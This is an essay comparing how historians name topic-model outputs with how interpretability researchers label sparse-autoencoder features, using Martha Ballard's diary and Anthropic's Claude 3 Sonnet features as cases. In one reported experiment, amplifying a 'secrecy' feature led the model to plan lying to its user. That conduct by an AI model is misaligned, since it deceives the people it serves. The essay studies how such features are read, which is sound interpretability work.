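# What humanists' critiques of topic modelling teach about reading concepts into neural network components

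## Topic models, sparse autoencoders and how their outputs get names

A topic model is a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur together in a collection of documents. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that breaks up the internal activity of another neural network, usually a language model, into a sum of simpler pieces. Historians and literary scholars took up topic models around 2010 to survey archives too large for anyone to read. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, have relied on SAEs since about 2023. A topic model returns numbered groups of words, and an SAE returns numbered pieces, each with a handful of text passages attached. Neither method names its outputs, so somebody has to look at the words or passages and write down what they are about. When do those words or passages justify saying what a group or piece means?

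In *Topic Modeling Martha Ballard's Diary*, Blevins ran a topic model on the diary that Ballard, a midwife in Maine, kept from 1785 to 1812. The model produced a group of words beginning "feel husband unwel warm feeble felt god great". Blevins labelled the group EMOTION, plotted it over the years, and interpreted its rise as Ballard writing more about her feelings.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic, and labelled one of the resulting features "secrecy or discreetness". When they set that feature to five times its highest observed strength, the model's working notes contained a plan to lie to the user and keep a secret.

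A bad label on the diary misleads the readers of one history blog, but a bad label on part of a language model can be used in a safety argument. For example, Anthropic's system card of April 2026, a published report on a model's capabilities and safety tests, cites features related to concealment. Few writers have compared the two practices, so most of the parallels between them are inferences rather than findings.

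### How a topic model works

The most common topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which the computer scientists Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003) introduced in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*. It is based on an account of how documents are produced that nobody takes literally. In this account, each document starts with a randomly drawn mixture of topics, say 70% of one and 30% of another. Each word is then chosen by picking a topic at random in those proportions and picking a word from that topic. In a lesson that teaches historians to run topic-modelling software, Graham, Weingart and Milligan (2012) picture an author filling a page from baskets of words, one basket per topic.

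A topic in this sense is a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary. Every word has some probability in every topic, though for most words it is close to zero. The chance of meeting a given word in a given document is then a sum over topics:

p(word | document) = Σ p(topic | document) × p(word | topic)

"Dirichlet" names the distribution that supplies the mixtures. The model does not use word order, and Blei and his co-authors point out that, as a result, it scattered the words of "William Randolph Hearst Foundation" over several topics. Each topic also has the same word probabilities in every document, regardless of who wrote it or when.

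Fitting a model means running the story backwards. The program has only the words, and it looks for mixtures and topics that make those words probable. Before it can start, the analyst has to say how many topics there are. In the version that most humanists have used, the program then assigns every word in the collection to a topic at random and goes over the words again and again, reconsidering each assignment in the light of all the others. Underwood (2012), in *topic modeling made just simple enough*, describes this as improving on a "wild guess". (Blei and his co-authors fitted their models by another procedure, variational expectation-maximisation, and seeded each topic with five documents.)

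A small example shows the mechanics. Here are three invented diary entries, with the little words already stripped out:

1. garden beans bed beans
2. fever doctor bed fever
3. beans garden fever doctor

The analyst asks for two topics, A and B, and the random start happens to deal the words out like this:

| Entry | Topic A | Topic B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | garden, bed, beans | beans |
| 2 | doctor | fever, bed, fever |
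| 3 | beans | garden, fever, doctor |

The program now picks up one word at a time, leaves it out of the count, and weighs the two topics for it:

weight = (copies of the word in the topic + 0.1) / (words in the topic + 0.5) × (words of this entry in the topic + 0.1)

The 0.1s are small constants that keep every assignment possible; Underwood calls them "fudge factors". The 0.5 is 0.1 for each of the five words in the vocabulary. For the stray "beans" in entry 1, topic A already holds two copies of "beans" among its five words, and the other three words of the entry are all in A, so A gets a weight of 2.1/5.5 × 3.1, or about 1.18. Topic B holds no other "beans" and nothing else from the entry, so it gets 0.1/6.5 × 0.1, or about 0.0015. The program draws a topic at random in proportion to these weights, so "beans" has a 99.9% chance of moving to A. The stray "doctor" in entry 2 moves to B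 in much the same way.

The evidence for "garden" in entry 3 is more mixed. Two of the three other words in the entry are assigned to B, which favours B, but the only other "garden" in the collection is assigned to A. The weights are 0.22 for A and 0.03 for B, so the "garden" in entry 3 moves to A with a probability of about 87%.

Suppose it does. Later passes mostly leave the new arrangement unchanged, but "bed" has one copy in each topic, and each copy has a little under one chance in four of switching topics each time the program processes it. Topic A now gives "beans" a probability of 0.48, "garden" 0.32, "bed" 0.17, and "fever" and "doctor" about 0.015 each. Topic B has the reverse pattern, with "fever" as its most probable word. Entry 3 is half topic A and half topic B.

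What the analyst sees of all this is a top-words list for each topic:

- A: beans, garden, bed
- B: fever, doctor, bed

Most people would label A "gardening" and B "illness", and they would be right. But they would be reading "bed" as a patch of soil in list A and as a piece of furniture in list B, a distinction that is not in the fitted model. In the model, "bed" is the same word with the same probability in both topics.

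### What a top-words list leaves out

Humanists mostly ran LDA in MALLET, a free program that the computer scientist Andrew McCallum and his collaborators first released in 2002. Meeks and Weingart (2013), in *The Digital Humanities Contribution to Topic Modeling*, call it "by far the most popular tool" in the field. This is their impression as editors, and it is hard to check. Du's *A Survey On LDA Topic Modeling In Digital Humanities* found that more than 70% of 53 studies presented at the field's main annual conference between 2011 and 2018 never named their software.

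Real lists are longer and much messier than the toy ones. One from Ballard's diary, which Blevins labelled "gardening", begins "gardin sett worked clear beens corn warm planted matters cucumbers". The historian Daniel London concedes that the list might look like nonsense at first glance, but thinks a reader's knowledge of context helps in interpreting it. The gardening label seems safe. The label EMOTION, given to another list, is more of a stretch because that list also contains "husband", "warm", "year" and "famely". Blevins described EMOTION only as the most descriptive label available.

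The lesson by Graham and colleagues includes a topic from MALLET's own sample files whose word list begins "test cricket Australian hill acting England northern leading ended innings" and later includes "society". They call the topic Australian cricket and remark that all the words could describe a cricket match, though this is a generous reading of "acting", "northern" and "society". "Hill" looks like a feature of the landscape, but the matching file is a short biography of Clem Hill, an Australian batsman. The label still fits, but a reader needs the document to see why "hill" is in the list.

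The number of words one reads from a topic's list also matters. Blei and colleagues fitted 100 topics to 16,000 news agency articles and printed the top fifteen words of four topics, with names they had chosen. The list for "Education" begins with school, students, schools, education and teachers, but further down it includes Manigat, Namphy and Haiti. Leslie Manigat was president of Haiti for a few months in 1988, and Henri Namphy held the office before and after him. These words may appear partly because Manigat had been a professor, or the model may have put two subjects into one topic. Someone who saw only the top five words would have no reason to question the name. In *Words Alone*, Schmidt criticises the practice of labelling topics from their top five to ten words.

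Blei and his co-authors explain in a footnote that they called their variables "topics" to draw on intuitions about text, but made "no epistemological claims" for them beyond their usefulness in representing probability distributions over sets of words. The humanists who borrowed the method wanted more from it, though some acknowledged how little a topic guarantees. Goldstone and Underwood, in *What Can Topic Models of PMLA Teach Us*, modelled about a century of a leading journal of literary scholarship. One of their topics consisted of common Italian words, such as "che gli piu nel lo", because articles that quote Italian quote a lot of it. They concluded that a topic is "neither more nor less than a pattern of co-occurring words", and that pattern can reflect a subject or a language.

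Another of their topics had "structure", "pattern", "form" and "unity" at the top. The four articles in which it was strongest appealed to general ideas of symmetry, or tied literary patterns to Neoplatonism and Renaissance number symbolism. None had anything to do with Claude Lévi-Strauss or structuralism, the mid-century movement associated with him, which is what anyone who knows the history of criticism will think of on seeing those words. The label "structuralism" would therefore be wrong, or at least too narrow, and readers couldn't tell this from the word list alone.

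The list also depends on choices that its readers seldom see. MALLET ranks words by their raw probability in the topic. Underwood's own program used a formula that favours words more common in the topic than elsewhere, though Underwood and Goldstone report that this made little practical difference. The number of topics made a large difference. Underwood's model had 150 topics and Goldstone's had 100, and they covered somewhat different years. Underwood's "structure" topic had no exact counterpart in Goldstone's model. The top example of that topic was a short letter on *Wuthering Heights*. Goldstone's model assigned 24% of the letter's words to a topic headed "time experience reality", 13% to one about novels, 12% to one about readers and interpretation, and the rest to other topics.

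Scholars disagree about how much this matters. Goldstone and Underwood compare the two models to a jigsaw puzzle cut into either 100 or 150 pieces, where no two pieces match but the picture is the same. They add that repeated runs with the same number of topics tend to differ only in minor ways. Shadrova is much more concerned in *Topic models do not model topics*. She argues that results vary with the random start and the chosen number of topics, so any collection allows far more models than anyone could compare, while the output still looks objective. The jigsaw comparison seems right about the word counts, which are the same under both models, but it gives less support to the topic labels. Each label belongs to one topic, and if that topic disappears when someone refits the model, a claim that rests on the label needs other support.

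### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, each layer computes a long row of numbers called the activation vector, usually written x. The individual numbers are hard to interpret. Templeton and colleagues inspected 50 randomly chosen neurons, the model's individual computing units, and found that a typical neuron responds in several unrelated contexts. They work from the hypothesis that the network represents concepts as directions in the space of activations, and that it fits in more directions than x has numbers by letting the directions overlap slightly.

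An SAE tries to recover those directions. It has two halves. The encoder computes

a = σ(Wx + b)

where W is a large table of learned weights, b is a row of learned offsets, and σ turns every negative result into zero. The output, a, is much longer than x. Each entry of a gives the strength of one feature on this token, and a strength of zero means that the feature is off. The decoder then rebuilds the original vector as

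x̂ = W′a + b′

Each column of W′ is a direction, so x̂ is a weighted sum of directions (plus a constant), with the strengths in a as the weights. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small, on average, over a large sample of text:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ aᵢ

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, which measures how far x̂ is from x. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the feature strengths and multiplies the total by λ, a number the researcher picks. Templeton and colleagues also multiply each strength by the length of its direction, so that the SAE cannot reduce the penalty by using small strengths with long directions.

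The penalty makes the features selective. Suppose x has only two numbers, (3, 4), and the SAE has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild x exactly by taking 3 of (1, 0) and 4 of (0, 1), or by taking 5 of (0.6, 0.8) alone. The strengths add up to 7 in the first solution and 5 in the second, so training favours the single feature. If activations like (3, 4) occur whenever the text mentions bridges, the feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) will be active each time, which makes it a candidate for the label "bridges".

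LDA and SAEs are both trained without labels such as "bridges" in the loss or the data, whatever closer mathematical relation the two methods have. LDA fits topics that make the words probable, and an SAE learns directions that can rebuild the activations with only a few active at a time. Neither objective measures whether a person can name the result. Templeton and colleagues call their own loss "only a proxy" for the interpretability they want, and they report little confidence that it is the best one.

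Interpretability researchers use "feature" both for a unit that an SAE has learned and for the meaningful concept they hope it corresponds to. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026), a replication led by philosophers, uses the first, technical sense and treats the match with a human concept as something to establish case by case. In this sense, a feature is a direction with a strength on each piece of text, and it may or may not mean anything to people.

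The 2024 work on Claude 3 Sonnet showed that the method could run on a commercial model. Anthropic's demonstration eight months earlier had used a one-layer transformer. For Sonnet, the team took activations from the middle of the model and trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token, and the reconstructed activations explained at least 65% of the variance in the originals. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were "dead", meaning they never activated in a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million in use. In the smallest SAE, only about 2% were dead.

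### What the top-activating examples show

Twelve million rows of strengths are no easier to read than the activations they came from, so researchers look at examples. They run a large body of text through the model and the SAE, rank the passages by how strongly each one activates a given feature, and print a few of the highest-ranked ones with the active words highlighted. These top-activating examples serve the same purpose for a feature as the top-words list does for a topic. Templeton and colleagues drew their examples from the top 20 passages.

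Some of these displays leave little room for disagreement about the feature's name. For example, every passage shown for one feature contains the words "Golden Gate Bridge". Others require the reader to generalise. The passages that Templeton and colleagues print for the feature they call "transit infrastructure" mention a railway bridge that every line has to cross, a tunnel between Oakland and San Francisco, the approaches to city bridges and tunnels, and an aqueduct near Wrexham. "Transit infrastructure" fits these passages, but "narrow crossings" would fit them too, and several are about choke points and delays.

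The examples printed for the "secrecy or discreetness" feature are even more loosely related. They include a conversation about black ops, advice that "you don't even have to tell anyone you did it", a line saying that blood must flow "only in the shadows", a remark that someone could have given to a synagogue under a pseudonym, and a complaint about secret laws and court orders. The passages do share a theme, but the label has to cover both giving anonymously to charity and deceiving a user, which are very different. A reader who saw the same five passages under the name "deception" would form quite a different idea of the feature.

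The team trained and displayed its features on general text resembling the model's original training data, and left out conversations in the format people use with Claude. Many of the snippets read like film subtitles or web forum comments. They are input to the model, not its output, so by themselves they show only what kind of writing activates a feature. Ronge and colleagues similarly point out that researchers generally derive labels entirely from text on which the feature is active, before anyone has looked at how the feature affects the model's behaviour.

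There are so many features that a person rarely writes the labels. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, for instance, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) give a language model ten phrases that activate a feature and ten that do not, and ask it for a short description. The description then tends to become the feature's name, whether a person or a model wrote it.

### Fit, show the top, name, conclude

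In the humanities, distant reading means drawing conclusions about many texts from computed patterns instead of reading them, and close reading means interpreting particular passages in detail and in context. Meeks and Weingart call topic modelling distant reading "in the most pure sense". Graham and Milligan (2013), in *Review of MALLET, produced by Andrew Kachites McCallum*, advise historians that topic modelling does not replace close reading.

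Put next to each other, the diary and the language model went through the same four steps.

| Step | Topic model | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Fit | The analyst chooses the texts and the number of topics, and the program sorts the words | The researcher chooses the texts, the layer, the number of features and the penalty, and training finds the directions |
| Show the top | The five to twenty most probable words | A few of the passages on which the feature is strongest |
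| Name | A scholar writes a word or phrase | A researcher or a second language model writes a phrase |
| Conclude | Ballard wrote more about her feelings as the years went by | The model has a feature for secrecy, which can make it plan to lie |

Each step discards information that might have been useful in the next. Fitting the topic model discards the diary's word order, and fitting the sparse autoencoder discards up to a third of the variance in Sonnet's activations. The display keeps only the strongest cases, and the name reduces those to a phrase, which is usually what people end up arguing about.

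The table doesn't show that researchers name only some of the items. Blevins writes that the EMOTION topic "leaped out at me". Templeton and colleagues had too many features to inspect them all, so they mostly searched with prompts about a concept that interested them and looked at which features activated. That is a sensible way to search a set of 34 million, but it means that the person naming a feature often had a name in mind before seeing the passages.

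Researchers can check a topic's name before drawing conclusions from it, but humanities scholars seldom reported doing so. Of the 53 studies in Du's survey, 23 reported how many topics they had used, 8 explained that choice, and only 5 reported any method of evaluating the model. Some of these scholars may have done checks that they had no room to describe in a conference abstract. Even so, someone reading the abstracts would usually have had little more than the label and the chart to go on.

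## How far topics and features are alike

Humanists' objections to topic models apply to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) only as far as the two methods are alike. People who use either method show the strongest cases of a topic or feature and then name it, but they could do this even if the mathematics were very different. The mathematics is also close. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, Girrbach and Akata (2026) derive the loss that trains an SAE from a topic model in the style of LDA. They work with embeddings, each of which is a single row of numbers that a network computes to represent a whole document or image.

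### From a topic model to the SAE loss

LDA generates words, and an embedding has no words in it, so Girrbach and Akata change what a topic produces. In their model, an embedding comes about like this:

1. Each document draws a mixture of topics, θ, from a Dirichlet distribution, as in LDA.
2. The document draws a number of contributions, which take the place of words. For each contribution, the model picks a topic from the mixture, then a direction close to that topic's own direction, then a strength.
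3. The embedding, D, is the sum of the contributions plus random noise.

On average, an embedding is then a weighted sum of topic directions, as LDA's expected word counts are a weighted sum of the topics' word probabilities. In this model, a topic is a direction and has no word list.

Some assumptions simplify the picture. Each document has a very large number of very small contributions, all contributions from one topic point in exactly the same direction, and the total for one topic is independent of the totals for the others. The contributions from topic k then add up to a single strength, aₖ, and the embedding becomes

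D = Wa + noise

where the columns of W are the topic directions. Apart from a constant, this is an SAE's decoder. The strengths are the mixture multiplied by an overall total, a = sθ.

To work out the strengths a from D, Girrbach and Akata look for the maximum a posteriori estimate, the strengths that are most probable given the embedding and some prior assumptions. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a set of strengths given the embedding is proportional to the likelihood (how probable the embedding would be with those strengths) times the prior (how probable the strengths were beforehand). Taking negative logarithms turns this product into a sum, and the most probable strengths minimise that sum.

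If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², the likelihood contributes ‖D − Wa‖² / 2σ². For the prior, Girrbach and Akata treat every mixture as equally likely, which contributes only a constant, and give the total s an exponential distribution, which makes large totals improbable and contributes βs. The constant β sets how quickly the probability falls. Since strengths are never negative and the mixture adds up to one, s is simply the sum of the strengths. The quantity to minimise is therefore

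‖D − Wa‖² / 2σ² + β Σ aₖ

Multiplying by 2σ² gives the SAE loss, with λ = 2σ²β. So on this reading, a researcher who picks a penalty λ is assuming something about how noisy the embeddings are and how large their totals tend to be.

An SAE can rebuild the earlier vector (3, 4) either with strengths of 3 and 4 on two directions or with a strength of 5 on a single one. As topic mixtures, the first is 43% of one topic and 57% of another, with a total of 7, and the second is 100% of one topic, with a total of 5. Both rebuild the vector exactly, so they have the same likelihood. With β = 1, the prior makes a total of 5 about 7.4 times as probable as a total of 7, so the single-topic mixture is more probable overall.

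Some newer SAEs replace the penalty with a fixed limit on how many features can be active at once. Finding the most probable strengths would then require an impractical search through combinations of topics, so Girrbach and Akata treat these SAEs as approximations to that estimate.

### How much the derivation proves

The paper's derivation doesn't fully support its title. A document's strengths match its topic mixture closely only when κ, a constant in the model, is large. But the SAE loss appears only when κ equals 1, and the strengths can then be far from the mixture. The same loss also follows from any model in which directions add up, the noise is Gaussian and each strength has an exponential prior. Sparse coding, which vision researchers developed in the 1990s, minimises much the same sum without any documents or themes. The derivation shows that reading an SAE as a topic model is consistent,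 at least approximately, but it can't show that the directions are themes, because nothing in the formula depends on what they stand for.

Girrbach and Akata conclude that features are thematic components, which combine to explain an embedding, rather than directions for steering a model. A lay summary on the conference page for *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* adds that this explains why SAEs "sometimes disappoint" when used to control a model. That is plausible, since one component of a mixture may have little effect alone. But their model describes how embeddings arise, not what a network does with them afterwards. Girrbach and Akata ran no steering experiments, so the evidence on steering comes from other people's failed attempts.

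They did test whether SAEs make good topic models. They trained SAEs with 3,072 features on embeddings of five text collections (newsgroup posts, film reviews, restaurant reviews, news stories and tweets) and three image collections. Then they fitted a word distribution to each feature, using the words of the documents or image captions in which it was active, and clustered the features into between 50 and 500 topics. They compared the results with those of eight neural topic models, but not with plain LDA, the method that most humanists used.

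A language model judged the results. In one task, it saw five of a topic's top words and an intruder from another topic, and had to find the intruder. Guessing would succeed 17% of the time. On the text collections, with 50 topics, the model succeeded 54% of the time for the SAE topics and 45% for the best competitor. With 500 topics, the figures were 40% and 32%. On images, the SAE topics' lead at 50 topics was negligible, 42.6% to 42.3%.

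Another of their tests is more worrying for anyone who relies on labels. The judge read a document and decided whether a topic was relevant to it. When the model counted a topic as active in the document, the judge called it relevant only 38% of the time for SAE topics and 29% for the best competitor. Girrbach and Akata attribute this to broad topics, which are hard to tie to a particular document, but the judge still could not see most of the active topics in the text. They also warn that a feature's strength does not always match the theme's importance.

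Girrbach and Akata use their method for distant reading of about 178,000 Japanese woodblock prints. They had a model write a caption for each print, then applied an SAE to embeddings of the captions. The resulting topics included "Domestic Scene" and "Kimono Design". Domestic scenes were most common between 1780 and 1804 and then declined, and traditional dress became much rarer in the twentieth century, which they attribute to changing customs and Western influence. They may well be right, but a humanist could raise all the usual objections to this analysis, and could add that the topics describe a model's captions rather than the prints.

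None of these experiments used the internal activations a language model produces as it processes text word by word. The formula would still apply, since D can be any row of numbers, but the interpretation is harder to transfer. An embedding summarises a document, whereas Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on activations from individual tokens. An activation in the middle of a sentence also carries grammar and clues to the next word, as well as subject matter. Girrbach and Akata acknowledge that even document embeddings encode sentiment, length and style along with themes.

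### Topic models made of features

In *Model Directions, Not Words*, Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2025) did use a language model's internal activations. One co-author, Blei, introduced LDA two decades earlier. They argue that the word lists in ordinary topic models express abstract themes, tones and styles poorly, so they replaced the words with SAE features.

They ran each document through Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight language model from Google, and applied an existing SAE with about 16,000 features. For each feature, they counted the tokens on which its strength was above the 80th percentile of its nonzero strengths. They then gave these counts to LDA as if they were word counts, and did something similar with two newer topic models. Instead of a list of top words, each topic had a list of feature descriptions that a language model had written in advance.

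They discarded features whose descriptions concerned programming, mathematics, grammar, formatting or very common words, along with features that were active too often, which left about 8,750. Without this filtering, the topic models did poorly. So close to half the features in this SAE were of no use for finding themes, which is some evidence against calling all token-level features thematic components.

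Some of the remaining features had wrong descriptions. To address this, Zheng and colleagues had a language model remove up to two features that seemed out of place from each topic's top twelve. They did the same for the word-based models, so the comparison is fair, but removing misfits also removes evidence that a topic is mixed.

The paper's opening example is "On Being Brought from Africa to America", an eighteenth-century poem by Phillis Wheatley, whom slave traders had taken to Boston as a child. Both word-based LDA and the feature-based version assigned the poem a religious topic. LDA's other topics were broad poetic themes. The feature-based version added one topic on history and civic life and another on race and cultural identity, which is much closer to what a reader would want to know about the poem.

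Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4.1 read a document with the topics that two models had assigned to it, and choose the set that captured it better. They did this for eight models on eight collections, once with topics shown as lists of words or feature descriptions and once with one-sentence summaries. A feature-based model came first in 14 of the 16 resulting rankings, and feature-based models beat their word-based counterparts in 42 of 48 comparisons. The advantage was largest on short emotional comments, poems and stories, where it averaged 195 Elo points, or about three wins in four. They also had 68 people rank topics for poems and Wikipedia articles, and the human rankings correlated with GPT-4.1's at between 0.76 and 0.95.

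Word lists still did better in some cases. On summaries of congressional bills, the judge preferred all three word-based models when it saw lists, probably because legal keywords are more precise than a feature description such as "references to government policies and legal regulations". In a separate rating of each list's coherence, on a scale from 1 to 3, LDA scored 2.96 on the bills and its feature-based version scored 2.88. On poems, LDA scored 2.30 and the feature-based version 2.61.

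The two kinds of model also found many of the same topics on the bills and on Wikipedia, where over 70% of the feature-based topics had a correlation of at least 0.5 with a topic that LDA had found from words alone. Almost none did on poems and emotional comments. This suggests that features and words sort documents in much the same way when the texts have a plain subject, but differ on tone and feeling.

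A set of labels can win this contest even when some of them are plainly wrong. One of the documents was Walt Whitman's poem about a live-oak growing alone in Louisiana. The word-based topics had words like "tree", "leaves" and "autumn". The feature-based ones had "emotional connections and feelings of companionship" and "themes of longing and escape", but also "instances of humor or comedic elements in the text" and a label about the biochemistry of plants. The judge chose the features, noting that the humour was irrelevant. The choice seems fair, since the poem is about loneliness.

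Zheng and colleagues report that they could steer Gemma towards a topic by combining its features. This is in tension with Girrbach and Akata's claim that thematic components do not steer, though that claim was about single features. Apart from steering, both papers judge features by how well they describe documents. The likeness to topic models is weaker in a safety report, which uses a feature to describe the model that processed the document.

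### Context, intervention and numbers

A language model computes each activation from the token and the text before it, so it can activate one feature for a flower bed and another for a sickbed, where LDA has only the word "bed". Shadrova's complaint that topic models cannot distinguish a state bar, a bar in a graph and a bar that serves drinks therefore applies much less to features.

The advantage shrinks when researchers add up features over a whole document, as Zheng and colleagues did, because the counts discard word order again. Shadrova jokes that such counting would make her own article the "cat + taxonomy paper", since it uses both words repeatedly, though in different sections. Counting features could likewise link concepts that appear in separate parts of a document. Context also creates a problem that word lists do not have. An activation may depend on something several pages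 back, so a person who sees only a short highlighted snippet may attribute the feature's strength to the wrong words.

Interpretability researchers have a clearer advantage in being able to intervene. They can run a network twice on the same text, once with a feature at its normal strength and once with it off, and compare the outputs. A historian who doubts the EMOTION label on a topic in Martha Ballard's diary can reread the entries or look for other records, but can't have Ballard write the diary again with less of that topic. This difference is probably the best reason to think that humanists' pessimism need not fully apply to features, provided that someone does the experiment and the result bears on the label.

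An SAE can have far more features than a topic model has topics. A scholar could read all 250 word lists from Goldstone and Underwood's two models in an afternoon, while looking at the roughly 12 million features in use in Sonnet's largest SAE, at ten seconds each, would take nearly four years of continuous work. With so many features, each can be narrower, and a single one is less likely to combine Haitian politics with schools. But people will never look at most of them, and someone who searches for a concept has a good chance of finding a feature that resembles it.

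Increasing the number of categories also does not settle how fine they should be. Shadrova objects that changing the number of topics may alter how specific they are, how much they overlap and how far each one extends through a text, with no way to adjust these separately. SAE researchers have tried to organise features into hierarchies from general to specific, but Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* that there are no agreed requirements for what makes a hierarchy meaningful. This looks like the same problem of deciding how fine the categories should be.

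### Whether themes are found or constructed

Shadrova's most basic objection is that texts do not contain topics that a program could extract. Her example is a one-sentence story in which a king dies and a queen dies after him. For a linguist, the topic may be whoever each clause is about, first the King and then the Queen. A literary scholar might see grief as the theme, and a social scientist might file the sentence under death or royalty. The word "grief" is not in the sentence, so the scholar has to supply it from a knowledge of people and stories and from the categories of a discipline. Linguists also disagree about what a topic is, and Shadrova cites a review that lists at least fifteen definitions. She concludes that scholars construct themes by interpretation and argument, and that word co-occurrence is no substitute for this.

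There is a fact about what a network computes, but this does little to distinguish features from topics. Given an activation vector and an SAE, the strength of a feature is a matter of arithmetic, and so is the probability of a word in a fitted topic. Shadrova accepts that a topic model reflects something objective, the result of a calculation over the words in a collection. She objects to treating the interpretation of that result as objective too, and a feature's label is also an interpretation.

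Researchers can use a feature's label, unlike a topic's, to make claims that experiments can test. If a researcher says that turning up the "secrecy" feature makes a model lie more often, an experiment can show this to be false, once people have agreed on what counts as a lie. No experiment will settle whether a poem is about grief, though critics can argue about that reading. People still choose the feature's name, and nothing in the network determines whether giving anonymously to a synagogue and deceiving a user belong under one heading.

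The network exists before anyone trains an SAE on it, but the features also depend on the size, penalty and sample of text that the researcher chose for the SAE. A true statement about a feature is therefore about the network as that particular SAE divides it up, which is one reason some researchers prefer to study neurons directly.

Shadrova distinguishes applied from scholarly uses of topic models. If a company uses topics to recommend products, its customers' behaviour will soon show whether they work. If chemists use them to suggest molecules, somebody can try to make the molecules. A scholarly account of the themes in a set of novels usually has no such outside test, so it depends entirely on the argument around it. Feature labels can be of either kind. A label that predicts what a model will do can be tested like the applied uses, but Shadrova's objection applies in full to one that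 only sums up what some passages have in common, as a theme in a novel does.

The table sorts the main objections on this basis. The verdicts are inferences, because the humanists wrote about topic models, not neural networks.

| Objection to topic models | Does it carry over to features? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The label rests on a few of the strongest items | Whole | Readers see a few top passages where they used to see a few top words |
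| No number of topics is the right one | Whole | The researcher chooses how many features the SAE has, and no agreed standard says how fine they should be |
| Scholars construct themes and do not extract them | In part | People choose the name, but an experiment can refute a prediction that someone bases on it |
| One topic can mix several subjects | In part | Features are narrower, but "secrecy or discreetness" still covers very different cases |
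| The model ignores word order | Not at all for a feature on one token | Activations depend on the preceding text, though counting features over a document discards the order again |
| Scholars cannot rerun the source to test a reading | Not at all | Researchers can change a feature's strength and run the network again |

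## What a label is being used to claim

A label such as "lying" becomes true or false only when someone uses it to make a claim. A linguist, a literary scholar and a social scientist would each give Shadrova's story of the king and queen a different topic, and none of them would be wrong, because they are answering different questions. She also discusses a headline about Mark Meadows, then White House chief of staff, being criticised for his handling of the pandemic. Its topic could be US politics, a period in Meadows's life, or world events that cause professional crises, depending on what the classification is for.

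People who label features also have different questions in mind, though they rarely say which. Take an invented SAE feature whose top-activating examples include "she lied to her sister about the money" and "everything he told the police was a lie". Somebody labels it "lying". A report on the model could then use the label to make any of these claims, from the weakest to the strongest:

1. Response: the feature is active on text about lying.
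2. Representation: the feature stands for the concept of lying, in whatever context it comes up.
3. Use: the model uses the feature to produce lies.
4. Attitude: the model intends to deceive.

Someone who reads that "the lying feature was active" could take it to mean any of the four. Templeton and colleagues similarly warn that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying in the real world are different things.

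### Response and representation

The response claim is the easiest to check. Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 varied passages, of which 300 are about lying. The feature is active on 100 passages, 90 of them about lying, so it misses the other 210 passages about lying. The researcher could fairly report that text is usually about lying when the feature is active, but could not conclude that a text has nothing to do with lying because the feature is inactive.

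Templeton and colleagues test the first of these percentages, which they call specificity, by checking whether the concept is reliably present when a feature is active. They had another Anthropic model, Claude 3 Opus, rate passages from 0 (the feature is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (the feature cleanly identifies the text).

Even the response claim can be false. In Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, Ronge and colleagues found a feature with the automatic label "references to coffee" that was also active on "coffin". When they turned the feature down, the model completed a sentence about a funeral with words like "casket" instead of "coffin". The feature seems to respond to the letters "coff". The response claim would be false in the same way for a feature labelled "lying" that was active on "lying on the beach".

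The representation claim needs more varied evidence. The feature should be active on a lie in German, and on a story, without the word "lie", in which a man who has gambled away the rent tells his landlord that the cheque is in the post. It should also be inactive on honest mistakes; otherwise it represents falsehood rather than lying. In *Words Alone*, Schmidt writes that humanists make similar assumptions about topics. They assume that a topic is coherent, so that its words belong together, and stable, so that it means the same thing in different kinds of document. In his experiments, some topics lacked coherence or stability.

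Some features pass tests like these. Templeton and colleagues report that many of theirs were active on the same concept in several languages, and even in images, although they had trained the SAEs only on text. A feature for security vulnerabilities was active both on vulnerable code and on general discussion of vulnerabilities. They find this encouraging, because an SAE trained on discussions of a danger might then pick up real cases of it. That is a reasonable hope, but the same breadth makes a feature called "lying" harder to interpret. If the feature is active both on lies and on discussions of lies, nobody can tell from its activity alone which is present.

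### Two conditions for representing a concept

A definition from philosophy helps with this problem. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, proposes that part of a network represents a learned concept if it meets two conditions:

- Coactivation: the part is active when the network is given instances of the concept.
- Functional role: removing or manipulating the part takes away or changes the role that the concept plays in the network's predictions.

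In his example, a part of a network represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds and the network can't solve ordinary addition problems without it. He means "represents" in the same sense that the variable *m* in Newton's law of gravity represents mass. Increasing *m* increases the predicted pull, but nobody thinks the equation has beliefs about mass.

Ronge and colleagues adopt the definition as a working hypothesis for SAE features, with a small change: coactivation concerns instances of the concept "in the input", and manipulating the feature must change the corresponding concept in the output. When they amplified a more reliable coffee feature, the model continued the prompt "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. The definition works well for coffee, which a language model can only write about. It is less clear how it applies to lies, because a model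 can tell them as well as write about them.

Suppose the invented feature is active both when the model lies and when it reads about lying. Whether it meets the coactivation condition depends on what counts as an instance. "The boy lied about the wolf" is a true statement about a lie, so it isn't an instance of lying. The model's own lie is an instance, but the model reads it back as it writes the next words. A researcher would therefore need to check that the feature was active before the false statement and not only after it.

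If the feature is active on all of the model's lies, it passes, because the condition doesn't limit what else may activate it. This makes the condition too easy to meet. Ronge and colleagues found a feature with a label about climate change that was active on more than 96% of all tokens, so it would also be active on nearly every mention of climate change. With the specificity requirement added, the invented feature fails as a representation of the model's own lying, though it may still represent something broader, such as the presence of a lie somewhere in the situation.

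To test the functional role, a researcher could remove the feature and look separately at what the model understands and what it does.

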